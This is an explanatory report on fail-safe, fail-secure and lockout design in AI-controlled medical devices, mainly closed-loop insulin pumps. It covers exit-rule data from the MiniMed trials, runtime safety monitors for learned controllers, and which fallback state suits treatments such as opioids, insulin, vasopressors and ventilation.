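# Safe-state transitions and override lockout in AI-controlled medical devices

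## What do fail-safe, fail-secure and lockout mean in a medical device?

A closed-loop medical device measures a variable in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. Some anaesthesia machines change the dose of anaesthetic according to the gas the patient breathes out, and some ventilators raise or lower oxygen according to the oxygen level in the blood. These devices automate small decisions that a nurse, a doctor or the patient would otherwise make many times a day.

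An automated medical device needs a safe state because its parts can fail. This is the condition the device enters after a fault, chosen by its designers as the least harmful one available. People will also sometimes want to override the device, which means giving a command that replaces or contradicts what it is doing or would allow. A device that refuses such a command, for a set time or altogether, has a lockout.

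### The parts of a closed-loop device

An insulin system for type 1 diabetes is a useful example. People with this disease produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must get it from outside the body. Too little insulin lets glucose rise to harmful levels, while too much can lower it so far that the person loses consciousness. An insulin pump delivers a background supply, called the basal rate, and larger doses at meals, called boluses. Pumps can work in steps as small as 0.01 units, according to the clinical reference site GlobalRPH (2026). In manual mode, the basal rate follows a fixed schedule. In a hybrid closed-loop system, the system adjusts the basal rate as the patient's glucose changes, but the user still requests boluses at meals.

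The system has four parts. The sensor is a small glucose monitor that the patient wears. The control algorithm compares each reading with a target and calculates a dose. It may run in the pump, a dedicated handheld controller or a phone app, according to *Comparison of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* on the patient-information site DiabetesNet. The actuator, the part that acts on the patient, is the pump. The user interface shows what the system is doing and takes commands. In its guidance to manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the same structure for closed-loop devices in general.

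The patient's body is part of the control loop. A dose changes the glucose level, which changes the sensor reading, which changes the next dose. Meals, exercise and illness disturb this loop from outside. The sensor may also measure only a stand-in for the quantity that matters. FDA gives the example of newborns on automatic oxygen, whose arterial blood may be impossible to sample continuously, so the device has to rely on a light-based reading through the skin.

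Engineers use separate words for the stages of a breakdown. *Failure state*, from the engineering association IEEE, defines a fault as the cause, an error as the wrong internal state that results, and a failure as the event in which the system stops delivering correct service. For example, a damaged glucose sensor is a fault, the falsely high glucose value it leaves in the algorithm's memory is an error, and the needless insulin dose that follows is a failure.

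A device that detects a problem early enough can end automatic control before it delivers the wrong dose. It then switches to another operating mode, called its fallback mode. In FDA's example, a drug-delivery device with a disconnected sensor alerts the user and continues at a preset rate, without feedback. An insulin pump could similarly return to its fixed basal profile. Whether a preset rate is the right choice depends on the drug and the patient.

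### Two kinds of door

The idea of failing safely is older than medical electronics. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces it to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, in which a broken wire made the signal show "stop". Electronic door locks show the difference between fail-safe and fail-secure, which matters for medical devices. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) technical bulletin for research buildings, explains that when the power goes out, a fail-safe lock leaves the door unlocked and a fail-secure lock leaves it locked.

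Fail-safe and fail-secure refer to entry from the outside, and people inside can usually still get out. NIH recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where someone may need to get in quickly. If a fail-secure door blocks an emergency crew, they use an override key or, failing that, tools such as a crowbar. Those tools have no equivalent for an implant in a patient's chest.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* and *fail secure* more generally. A fail-safe system avoids damage to life and property when it fails, though the failure might compromise security. A fail-secure system stays secure when it fails, though the failure might still cause damage.

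A door whose lock and card reader keep working on a backup battery during the power cut would be fail-operational. IEEE reserves that term for systems that maintain full function through redundancy, and notes that they are necessary where no safe stopped state exists. A stopped train is usually safe, but a patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator needs it to keep running.

Healthcare texts do not always distinguish fail-safe from fail-secure. O'Reilly's *Considerations for Design of High-Reliability Healthcare Systems*, a page from an exam guide for hospital IT technicians, uses "fail-safe or fail-secure" as two names for one property, failing predictably and without harm. Computer security also blurs the two terms. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles, including that systems should be fail-safe. Massacci writes in *Is 'deny access' a valid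 'fail-safe default' principle* that security designers have always read this as an instruction to deny access. For a door, denying access is called fail-secure. Massacci doubts that the principle is still enough when computers run cars and planes.

In the rest of this report, "fail-safe" describes a design that leaves the patient in the least danger when something fails. "Fail-secure" describes a design that leaves access closed after a failure or a suspected intrusion. "Fail-operational" describes a design that keeps delivering essential treatment after a failure, even if some functions are lost.

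Under these definitions, a device can be both fail-safe and fail-secure, unlike a door, which can only be either unlocked or locked when it fails. An insulin pump that loses its sensor could drop to a preset basal rate and stop accepting commands from a phone. The two aims conflict when the patient's safety depends on someone being able to access the device.

### Why the two aims collide in medicine

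This is clearest with implants. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical patient who arrives unconscious and alone at an emergency room, perhaps in a foreign country. The patient has an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously fast heart rhythm back to normal. Staff may need to read its records, change its settings, or switch it off so that a shock does not injure the surgeons. If the implant accepts commands from any hospital's equipment, staff can do all of this, but so can an attacker with similar equipment. Limiting it to equipment the patient has approved would shut out the emergency room as well as the attacker. An attacker could also use a back door built for emergency equipment.

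*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Fu and Kohno, 2008) describes a conflict in how an implant should respond to a programmer, the external unit doctors use to adjust it. The implant should respond immediately when a doctor uses the programmer, but not at all when an attacker does. The unit and the command can be identical in both cases, and as far as Denning and colleagues knew, an implant had little or no means of telling them apart.

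The same problem arose in aviation in 2015, when the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used a door built to stop hijackers to lock the captain out of the cockpit. Knocking on the door or even smashing it could not show that the captain was crew, because a hijacker might do the same, according to The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525*.

The medical papers here concern implants that run on fixed rules. Their argument should largely apply to learned controllers too, because the device checks who is giving a command before the algorithm acts on it, and this check does not depend on how the algorithm was built.

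James, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Security and Safety*, reviewed the known ways of giving emergency staff access to an implant and concluded that none can maximise safety, security and accountability at the same time. They also argue that, during an emergency, a device that blocks access is clinically indistinguishable from one with the wrong settings. They base both conclusions on engineering constraints and research into how people work under stress, not on counts of injured patients, and their review does not cover AI control systems.

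### Faults, mistakes and intruders

An insulin pump can give a wrong dose for three reasons. The first is a fault, such as a sensor reading too high, which causes the algorithm to give too much insulin without anyone commanding it. The second is a mistaken but authorised override, such as when a wearer who is allowed to request a bolus enters lunch twice. The third is an unauthorised override, in which someone without permission gives the command.

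These call for different defences. A password does not prevent the double lunch, because the wearer knows it, but a limit on the command itself can help. Halperin and colleagues want physicians or manufacturers to set bounds on what patients can change, so that nobody can turn up their own implanted morphine pump. Such a bound can be a soft limit, which the user can override after a warning, or a hard limit, which the user cannot override at the device. A hard limit on dose also caps the harm an intruder can do, but neither kind of limit fixes a faulty sensor.

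Authorisation also does not determine whether a decision is correct, since an authorised clinician can choose the wrong setting and a stranger with no credentials can choose the one that saves the patient. Halperin and colleagues suggest that a device might relax its rules when it detects an emergency, assuming that help from a weakly authorised or anonymous person does less harm than no help at all. Patients who alter their own implants without a prescription are hard to classify in any such scheme. Denning and colleagues exclude them and consider only attacks by third parties, whereas Halperin and colleagues list patients among the possible insider threats.

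A rule for accepting commands can therefore refuse an intervention that the patient needs or accept one that does harm. Making the rule stricter blocks more harmful commands but also more needed ones, just as moving the cut-off of a medical test reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The designer can reduce both errors only with better information, such as a reliable sign that the patient is in an emergency.

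The harm a lockout can do depends on how the device behaves while it refuses commands. Blocking a nurse's command matters little if the algorithm is dosing correctly, but it matters a great deal if the algorithm is working from a bad reading. The case for a lockout therefore rests partly on how far people can trust the device's controller.

### What counts as an AI device

Controllers range from fixed rules to behaviour learned from data. At the simple end, the algorithm follows a decision table that its designers took from clinical guidelines. A PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) uses a fixed formula instead:

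u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here u is the insulin rate and e is the gap between measured glucose and the target. The three terms respond to the current gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. Fuzzy logic controllers use graded rules, such as "if glucose is high and rising, give somewhat more insulin".

Model predictive control (MPC) adds a mathematical model of the patient. At each step, the algorithm uses the model to predict glucose levels under various sequences of doses, picks the best sequence, delivers only its first dose, and repeats the calculation when the next reading arrives. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data. It may be a neural network trained to map readings to doses, or it may be trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, usually on simulated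 patients.

For safe states and overrides, it is more useful to count older kinds of controller as AI, not only systems that learn from data. Any controller that adjusts treatment by itself raises questions about both, and most of the experience comes from the older kinds. Commercial insulin systems run on PID, MPC or fuzzy logic, according to GlobalRPH. Some writers define AI more narrowly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes AI applications as ones whose behaviour comes essentially from large volumes of data and not from fixed programmed rules, which would exclude a PID pump.

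There is little evidence on how learned controllers perform in patients. The 2026 review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial in which a neural network kept glucose in the target range 86.1% of the time, against 87.5% for an established MPC algorithm, with one-sixth of the computation. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* includes another pilot, by Pryor and colleagues, in which six adults spent one week on a system called AIDANET and one week on their usual commercial system. AIDANET used an 11-kilobyte neural network in place of an MPC algorithm of about 3,500 kilobytes. In a later comparison, 99% of the network's small automatic doses fell within about 0.03 units of what the original algorithm would have given. The network therefore copied the algorithm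 well, but this is little evidence of how a controller that worked out its own way of dosing would perform.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, write that problems with safety and training efficiency have hindered clinical use of these more independent controllers. Some newer designs mix the categories. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, combined a learned model of the patient with predictive planning, then passed every dose through a fixed safety layer that keeps it within programmed bounds. They tested the controller on virtual patients.

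Lessons about detecting problems are harder to apply to learned controllers than lessons about access. When a fixed-rule pump gives a wrong dose, an engineer can usually trace it to a broken part, a bad reading or a particular rule. A model-based controller can also go wrong because the patient no longer matches the model, but an engineer can inspect the model. A neural network can produce a wrong dose even when the sensor and pump work properly, because the patient's condition is unlike anything in its training data. A check that looks only for broken components will miss this kind of error.

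## How does a device decide that automatic control must stop?

Commercial closed-loop devices mostly check for signs of trouble that their designers listed in advance, such as a missing reading, a pump that does not respond, or a dose stuck at its limit. Each sign has a threshold, and crossing it ends automatic control. A device's exit criteria are the conditions that end automatic control and the information the device gives the user when that happens. FDA's definition of the term covers only the information given to the user.

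A device usually has to infer trouble from indirect signs, and the same sign can have different causes. Three hours of high glucose may mean that insulin is leaking onto the skin, or that the wearer ate a large dinner and forgot to request a bolus. Without other evidence, the device has to treat both cases the same way.

### Faults in the device's own parts

Missing sensor data is the easiest fault to detect. In *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) recommend that an insulin system tolerate a few missing glucose values, which are common, but stop calculating doses and switch to a fallback therapy after about 10 to 20 minutes without a value. With a reading every five minutes, that means two to four missing readings in a row. They wrote before any closed-loop insulin system was on the market and drew partly on their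 experience of building prototypes, so the figure is closer to expert judgement than to a trial result.

A wrong reading is harder to catch than a missing one, because it looks like any other number. Pressure on a glucose sensor, mostly at night, can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. A newly inserted sensor needs hours to settle, and Blauw and colleagues have seen this take more than 12. A second sensor can reveal a bad reading, but the device needs other evidence to tell which sensor is wrong. Blauw and colleagues suggest up to three fingerstick blood tests, so that the software can discard an outlier.

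Sensors in other devices have similar weaknesses. According to FDA's guidance, the brain-wave sensors that guide automatic anaesthesia can pick up electrical noise from a surgeon's cautery tool, and pulse oximeters can become less accurate at low oxygen levels, where accuracy matters most.

Actuators can fail while appearing to work. An insulin pump delivers through an infusion set, a thin tube that ends in a small cannula under the skin. Modern pumps can measure back-pressure in the tube, but many infusion-set failures do not trigger the pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. For example, if the cannula slips out, insulin may flow freely onto the skin, and the only sign is that glucose stays high despite the insulin.

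*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes an algorithm that looks for this pattern. Its designers tried every combination of five settings, including two time windows and a threshold for the slope of the glucose curve, and chose the one that came closest to catching every failure without false alarms. On the data they used for tuning, the algorithm caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day. Its alerts came when glucose was fairly high, but before patients had noticed the failure. The algorithm ran on recorded data, so the study cannot show whether patients would have acted on the earlier warning.

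Closed-loop control must also stop, according to Blauw and colleagues, if the software cannot communicate reliably with the pump. They want the pump to report after each dose how much insulin it actually delivered. Without that report, the system cannot calculate insulin on board, the insulin already in the body that has yet to act, and may give a dose on top of one it has no record of. Even the wearer's posture can interrupt communication, because radio waves travel poorly through water and a body between transmitter and receiver can block them.

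Interruptions to automatic control can be rare under close supervision. In the trial reported in *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, 12 adults spent a total of 648 hours on a closed-loop system, which ran automatically for 99.2% of that time. The interruptions came from sensor or pump changes, brief losses of communication, and a flat battery.

All of these checks run in software, which can freeze. A watchdog timer is a countdown that the main program must restart at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and forces a reset or a change of mode. But a watchdog cannot detect a program that calculates the wrong dose and still restarts the countdown on time. Blauw and colleagues therefore propose adding a "safety processor" that checks the main processor's essential functions, preferably from a different manufacturer so that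 the two processors are less likely to share a defect. If the main processor fails, the safety processor stops the pumps and sounds an alarm.

### Signs that the treatment is not working

Some triggers are based on the treatment and the patient rather than the device's components. One is delivery that stays at its maximum or minimum. A controller already delivering the maximum cannot respond if the patient needs more. FDA recommends that a device alert the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

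An insulin pump may be stuck at its maximum because the patient needs more insulin than the limit allows, because the insulin is not reaching the body, or because the sensor is reading too high. If the sensor is reading too high, every further hour adds to an overdose. A pump stuck at its minimum may be responding correctly to low glucose, or the sensor may be reading too low while the patient's true glucose climbs.

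The other trigger is a patient response outside the expected range. FDA asks manufacturers to plan for differences between patients and for changes within one patient over time, including those caused by other drugs, meals and movement. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) gives the example of a wearer who eats without entering the meal in the insulin system, so the system gives no meal dose and glucose rises. A controller or pump malfunction can cause the same rise, so a monitor can detect the deviation without identifying its cause.

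A device can also fail to detect a change in the patient. In the interviews reported in *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026), some users had become more active, for example after starting a physical job. Their pumps kept dosing for the old activity level, which could cause several episodes of low glucose a day. Health services advised them to switch off automatic mode until the pump had adapted. In these accounts the user ended automatic control, although the device had the glucose readings that showed the problem.

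### The exit rules of the MiniMed 670G

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system to win commercial approval, shows how strict exit rules affect daily use. Its algorithm is fixed, not learned, and recalculates the basal rate every five minutes. In *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report a crossover trial in which adults used the system for seven weeks with a standard insulin and seven weeks with a faster one. The trial was about the insulins, but they also counted how often automatic mode ended among the 37 people in the final analysis.

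| Reason for exit | Rule | Faster insulin | Standard insulin | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | Above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 mg/dL for 3 hours | 142 | 217 | 359 | 30% |
| Maximum delivery | 4-hour limit, plus 1.5 hours at a "safe basal" rate | 104 | 90 | 194 | 16% |
| Minimum delivery | 2.5-hour limit, plus 1.5 hours at a "safe basal" rate | 75 | 69 | 144 | 12% |
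| User disabled automatic mode | User's choice | 85 | 86 | 171 | 14% |
| User suspended the pump | User's choice | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1% |
| Unidentified | Unknown | 159 | 158 | 317 | 27% |
| All exits | | 568 | 626 | 1,194 | 100% |

Well over half of the exits came from the three rules that monitor the patient's glucose and the dose. The table doesn't list sensor and communication faults separately, so some of them may be among the 317 unidentified exits.

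Ozer and colleagues recorded 29 blocked infusion sets in the trial. Even if each one had led to a high-glucose exit, the other 330 high-glucose exits would have had a different cause, such as a meal dose that was too small or a leak that raised no alarm. These exits were also about a third less frequent with the faster insulin, in the same people using the same algorithm. With only 37 participants, some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that the rule responded to the speed of the drug as well as to faults.

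The exits kept people out of automatic mode for long periods. Volunteers had to be willing to stay in it at least 80% of the time but averaged only 68% to 69%. They averaged roughly two to three exits per person per week, depending on whether the count covers all 14 weeks of treatment or only the ten that Ozer and colleagues analysed.

Children left automatic mode more often. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) reports 5.8 exits per child per week among 105 children aged 7 to 13 who were followed for three months. Most exits came from prolonged high glucose, failed sensor checks, or a missed calibration (a fingerstick reading that the sensor needed at intervals). The children still spent a median of 81% of the time in automatic mode, and none had severe low glucose.

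### How later insulin systems changed the rules

Reaching maximum delivery started a countdown to an exit from automatic control on the 670G, but its successor, the MiniMed 780G, can respond by giving more insulin. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by European and international diabetes societies, describes this extra dose, an automatic correction bolus that the pump gives when basal delivery has been at its maximum, glucose is above 120 mg/dL, and the calculated correction is more than 10% of the maximum insulin limit. A 2026 German and Austrian guideline, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, describes the same rule. The extra dose is the right response if the patient needs more insulin, but the wrong one if the sensor reads too high.

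Exits from automatic control are now much rarer. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, Nally, Sherr and colleagues (2026) tested the pump for about three months with a newer sensor that needs no calibration. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports on 4,120 people who used the pump in daily life.

| System and users | Exits per person per week | Time in automatic mode | Source |
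|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, children aged 7–13 | 5.8 | 81% (median) | Forlenza and colleagues |
| 670G, adults | About 2–3 (calculated) | 68–69% | Ozer and colleagues |
| 780G, everyday users | 0.9 | 94% | *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* |
| 780G with newer sensor, ages 7–17 | 0.9 | Over 93% | Nally and colleagues |
| 780G with newer sensor, adults | 0.6 | Over 96% | Nally and colleagues |

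Most of the drop was in exits made by the system. Everyday 780G users ended automatic control about 0.5 times a week, and the system ended it 0.4 times. In Ozer and colleagues' trial of the older system, user exits work out at about 0.3 to 0.5 a week, which is a similar rate. System exits there were between 1.3 and 2.7 a week, depending on the weeks covered and on whether users or the system made the unidentified exits. The two groups of users differ, so this comparison is approximate.

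There is little sign that fewer exits from automatic control led to more harm. In Nally and colleagues' study, time in the target glucose range rose from 54% to 71% in the younger group and from 67% to 80% in adults. Time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly in the younger group, from 1.6% to 1.9%, and did not change significantly in adults. Two adults had severe low glucose after giving themselves insulin, and another developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by lack of insulin. The investigators, some of whom worked for Medtronic, attributed none of these events to the device. The study had no control group.

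The FLAIR trial, which *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises, provides stronger evidence because it directly compared the 670G with the newer system in adolescents and young adults. The newer system kept glucose in range for longer, with similar time below range and fewer alerts. But its dosing algorithm had changed along with its alerts and exits, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of relaxing the exit rules.

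Some manufacturers have dropped the time limit on high glucose, but Insulet's Omnipod 5 still returns to manual mode if glucose stays high for a set time, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025). *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports that newly diagnosed young people using the Omnipod 5 spent a median of 97% of the time in automatic mode over three months. Such a limit therefore need not cause many exits from automatic mode, though newly diagnosed patients often still make some insulin, which makes their glucose easier to control.

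All of these systems use fixed algorithms. Checks for a lost sensor or a blocked tube should work equally well with a learned controller, because they do not depend on how the device calculates the dose. Limits on time at maximum or minimum delivery work less well, because a learned controller could give a badly wrong dose from the middle of its range.

### How false alarms add up

A check that runs all day has to be extremely reliable. Suppose, as an illustration, that a device checks for a fault every five minutes and that each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. There are 288 five-minute intervals in a day:

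288 × 0.005 = 1.44

A device that makes 2,016 checks a week, each right 99.5% of the time when nothing is wrong, would end automatic control wrongly about 1.4 times a day, or ten times a week. Everyday 780G users had only 0.4 system exits a week. Even if every one of those exits was false, the device could raise only one false alarm in about 5,000 checks to match that rate.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad checks in a row. If the errors in this illustration were independent, two consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 139 days (0.005 × 0.005 × 288 = 0.0072 a day). But real sensor errors tend to cluster. Pressure on a glucose sensor for 15 to 30 minutes can spoil three to six readings in a row. Requiring enough bad checks to outlast such an episode would also delay the response to a genuine fault by 15 to 30 minutes.

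The value of an alarm also depends on how common the fault is. The infusion-set detector that caught 71.8% of failures gave 0.28 false alarms a day. If a patient changes the set every three days and one set in ten fails, there would be one failure a month. In that month the detector would give about eight false alarms and have a 72% chance of catching the real failure, which works out to about twelve false alarms for every failure caught. Blauw and colleagues warn that people ignore alarms when there are too many, and they would keep only those that require the patient to do something.

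*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in electricity networks, where software hands control to a conventional optimiser when a learned controller's uncertainty is too high. With a strict setting, the software handed over control in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaking the network's operating limits. A looser setting reduced handovers to 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that cost. Losing six percentage points of protection may be acceptable in a power network, but the designer of a medical device would also need to know which patients lost that protection.

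### What changes with a learned controller

A learned controller can pass every check described so far and still give a wrong dose to a patient unlike those in its training data. A standard neural network produces a dose for any input, and the dose does not indicate whether the input is unfamiliar.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared eight reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using virtual patients with three forms of diabetes in three age groups. Controllers that kept within the limits for the patients they were trained on frequently broke them for new patients. The controllers recommended meals and bolus doses, which the virtual patient could decline, and did not run a pump directly.

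Designers respond by adding a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during use and can trigger a change of mode. Kwon and colleagues' version, which they call a shield, checks each recommendation before it takes effect. A second neural network predicts the patient's glucose for each of the controller's most likely choices, and the shield lowers the probability of choices predicted to lead to unsafe levels. Its lower limit is 80 mg/dL, rather than the clinical threshold of 70 for low glucose, to leave a margin for prediction errors. If glucose is already below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and calls for carbohydrate, whatever the prediction.

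The shield increased time in range by 13% to 14% for the strongest controllers. But Kwon and colleagues switched off its predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made it repeatedly recommend unnecessary carbohydrate. This avoided false alarms but reduced protection just above the danger level. The second network can also be wrong about an unfamiliar patient, although it adjusts its predictions using the patient's recent data.

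An older monitor relies on rules that people can read. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a monitor that uses only the sensor values entering a controller and the commands leaving it. Experts write rules that forbid certain commands in certain situations. A rule of this kind might forbid a higher insulin dose when glucose is already low and falling. In the notation Zhou and colleagues use, a rule has the form

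G (φ1 ∧ φ2 ∧ … ∧ φm ⇒ ¬u)

Here G means "at all times during use", each φ is a condition such as "glucose is below a threshold", and ¬u means "do not give command u". Experts choose the conditions, but the thresholds come from data. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into simulated insulin systems and used the runs that ended in danger to fit the thresholds to each virtual patient.

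They tested the monitor on two controllers with 20 virtual patient profiles. They scored it by F1, a measure that combines the share of real hazards a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The monitor's average F1 score was up to 1.4 times that of the monitors they compared it with, and it missed fewer hazards and raised fewer false alarms. It also corrected unsafe doses, but this prevented only 54% of hazards. Glucose responds slowly to a wrong command, which gives the monitor time to act. Rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect about 90 minutes after delivery, according to Blauw and colleagues. But a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the best time to stop an overdose is before delivery.

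The monitor could be placed around a learned controller, because it does not need to know how the controller works. But Zhou and colleagues assumed that the sensor data were correct, so their tests don't show how the monitor handles bad readings. They also set the thresholds using faults they had inserted themselves, and a learned controller may fail in ways those faults didn't cover.

Another way to handle an uncertain patient response is to reduce the dose and keep automatic control running. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer that does this to a model predictive controller. The layer estimates a range for insulin on board by allowing the speed of the patient's insulin action to vary by 30% in either direction. It chooses a limit from that range to suit the patient's current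 state, then multiplies the controller's dose by a number between 0 and 1 to stay within the limit. In ten virtual adults, time in the healthy range rose from 83.8% to 92.7%, and time with low glucose fell from 2.1% to zero.

Some monitors check a longer period of treatment. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) checks whether glucose is above 180 mg/dL for less than 25% of a day. The monitor can declare a failure once the total reaches six hours, without waiting for the day to end. Ending the check early cut computing time by an average of 17.5% on 100 simulated glucose traces. But a patient would already have had six hours of high glucose before the alarm, so the method is better suited to auditing a controller than to stopping it in time.

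All of these monitors for whole insulin controllers have been tested only in simulation. Anaesthesia may need similar protection, since researchers have also trained reinforcement-learning controllers to adjust the flow of propofol, a common anaesthetic (*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, 2025).

Out-of-distribution detection looks directly for unfamiliar situations by measuring how far the current one is from the training data. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) applies it to a surgical robot that learned to stitch. The system estimates the uncertainty of its learned model and raises a flag when that uncertainty is too high. It detected a dropped needle in repeated runs. The researchers let the robot continue after each flag to observe its behaviour, so the experiment does not show that stopping it would have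 been safe.

A flag can also trigger a change of controller. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a machine could soon reach. If any of them is unsafe, the system switches from the learned controller to a separate safety controller. This works only if the designers can specify how the machine moves from one state to the next. If a patient's metabolism differs from the model's, that calculation can be wrong for the same reason as the dose.

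A simpler detector can work better than a more elaborate one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a detector that compares how likely a change is in the forward direction with how likely it is in reverse. The comparison added no benefit, and a version that used only the forward likelihood was more precise and raised the alarm sooner. The paper also warns that developers can tune a detector to a public set of test anomalies, and recommends testing on kinds of anomaly withheld from them. For an insulin controller, that could mean tuning the detector on sensor faults and missed meals, then testing it on patients with an illness absent from the training and tuning data.

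## Which state should the device enter, and how does it get there?

When automatic control ends, a device can stop treatment, hold the last rate, move to a preset rate, switch to a simpler backup controller, or hand control to a person. None of these is safe for every treatment. Stopping an infusion pump protects a patient who is getting too much opioid, but stopping a ventilator can kill a patient who cannot breathe without it.

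The best state can also vary between faults in the same device. An insulin pump should stop when glucose is low and falling. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump cannot detect whether glucose is low or high, and it needs to keep delivering some insulin.

### How soon stopping does harm

Patients can go without treatment for anything from seconds to hours. The times in this table are rough figures from general physiology and vary from patient to patient.

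| Treatment | How soon stopping can do harm | Main danger of holding the last rate | Fallback that usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid pain relief | Pain within minutes, but little danger to life | Breathing slows or stops | Stop and alert staff |
| Insulin | Hours | Low glucose, if the last rate was high | Preset basal rate |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure | Minutes | Pressure too high, or too low if the patient gets worse | Fixed rate within limits, with an urgent alarm |
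| Drugs that lower blood pressure | Minutes | Pressure falls too far | Reduced rate or stop, with an urgent alarm |
| Ventilation | Minutes | Settings no longer match the patient's needs | Fixed settings, then ventilation by hand |
| Pacing | Seconds, if the heart has no reliable rhythm of its own | Heart rate does not rise with exertion | Simple backup pacing |

The safe state is easiest to choose for opioids. After surgery, patients often get them from a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. Because an overdose can stop a patient's breathing, *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) treats stopping the pump as safe for a reasonable time, even though the patient may be in more pain. That pain can be severe. In *Are Your PCA Pumps Accurate and Working* (AJN Off the Charts), a patient describes struggling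 with bone pain just after surgery, during the few minutes nurses needed to replace a failed pump.

Lee and colleagues point out that stopping insulin delivery is not a safe default, because high glucose is harmful too. Pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so a patient whose pump stops has little insulin left after several hours and can develop ketoacidosis.

Drugs that control blood pressure leave much less time. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that automatically adjust vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A change in the infusion rate of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, takes three to five minutes to affect the patient's pressure. A patient who depends on the drug could therefore be in danger within minutes if the infusion stops.

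With drugs that lower blood pressure, leaving the pump running can be more dangerous than stopping it. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a US registry of patients treated for very high blood pressure. Among those with neurological emergencies, 6% had such a large drop in pressure that staff had to stop the drug. Mortality was about 3.5 times as high in these patients, though the low pressure may not have caused the deaths. For a future automatic system, the paper suggests a "safe mode" in which the pump runs at a fixed rate within set limits and sounds loud alarms. The right limits would depend on whether the drug raises or lowers pressure.

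Even a deliberate pause in ventilation can be fatal. During an operation, staff may pause the ventilator so that the patient's moving lungs do not blur an X-ray, and Lee and colleagues report that patients have died because nobody restarted it. They prefer a design in which the ventilator sends the X-ray machine the timing of each breath. The machine can then take the picture in the short gap after the patient breathes out, while the ventilator keeps running.

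A pacemaker has the least time to reach a safe state. A patient whose heart does not beat reliably by itself can faint within seconds if pacing stops, so the pacemaker needs a backup that starts automatically.

Handing control to a person is therefore only part of a fallback for the faster treatments; the device also has to deliver something until that person responds. According to Felippe and colleagues, clinicians who adjust vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure.

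### Holding the last rate or returning to a preset one

Holding the last rate is a reasonable response to a brief loss of signal, but the harm it can do grows with time. Suppose an insulin pump was giving 3 units an hour to bring down high glucose when it lost its sensor signal, and the patient now needs only 1 unit an hour. Holding the rate gives the patient 1 unit too much after half an hour and 16 units too much after an eight-hour night.

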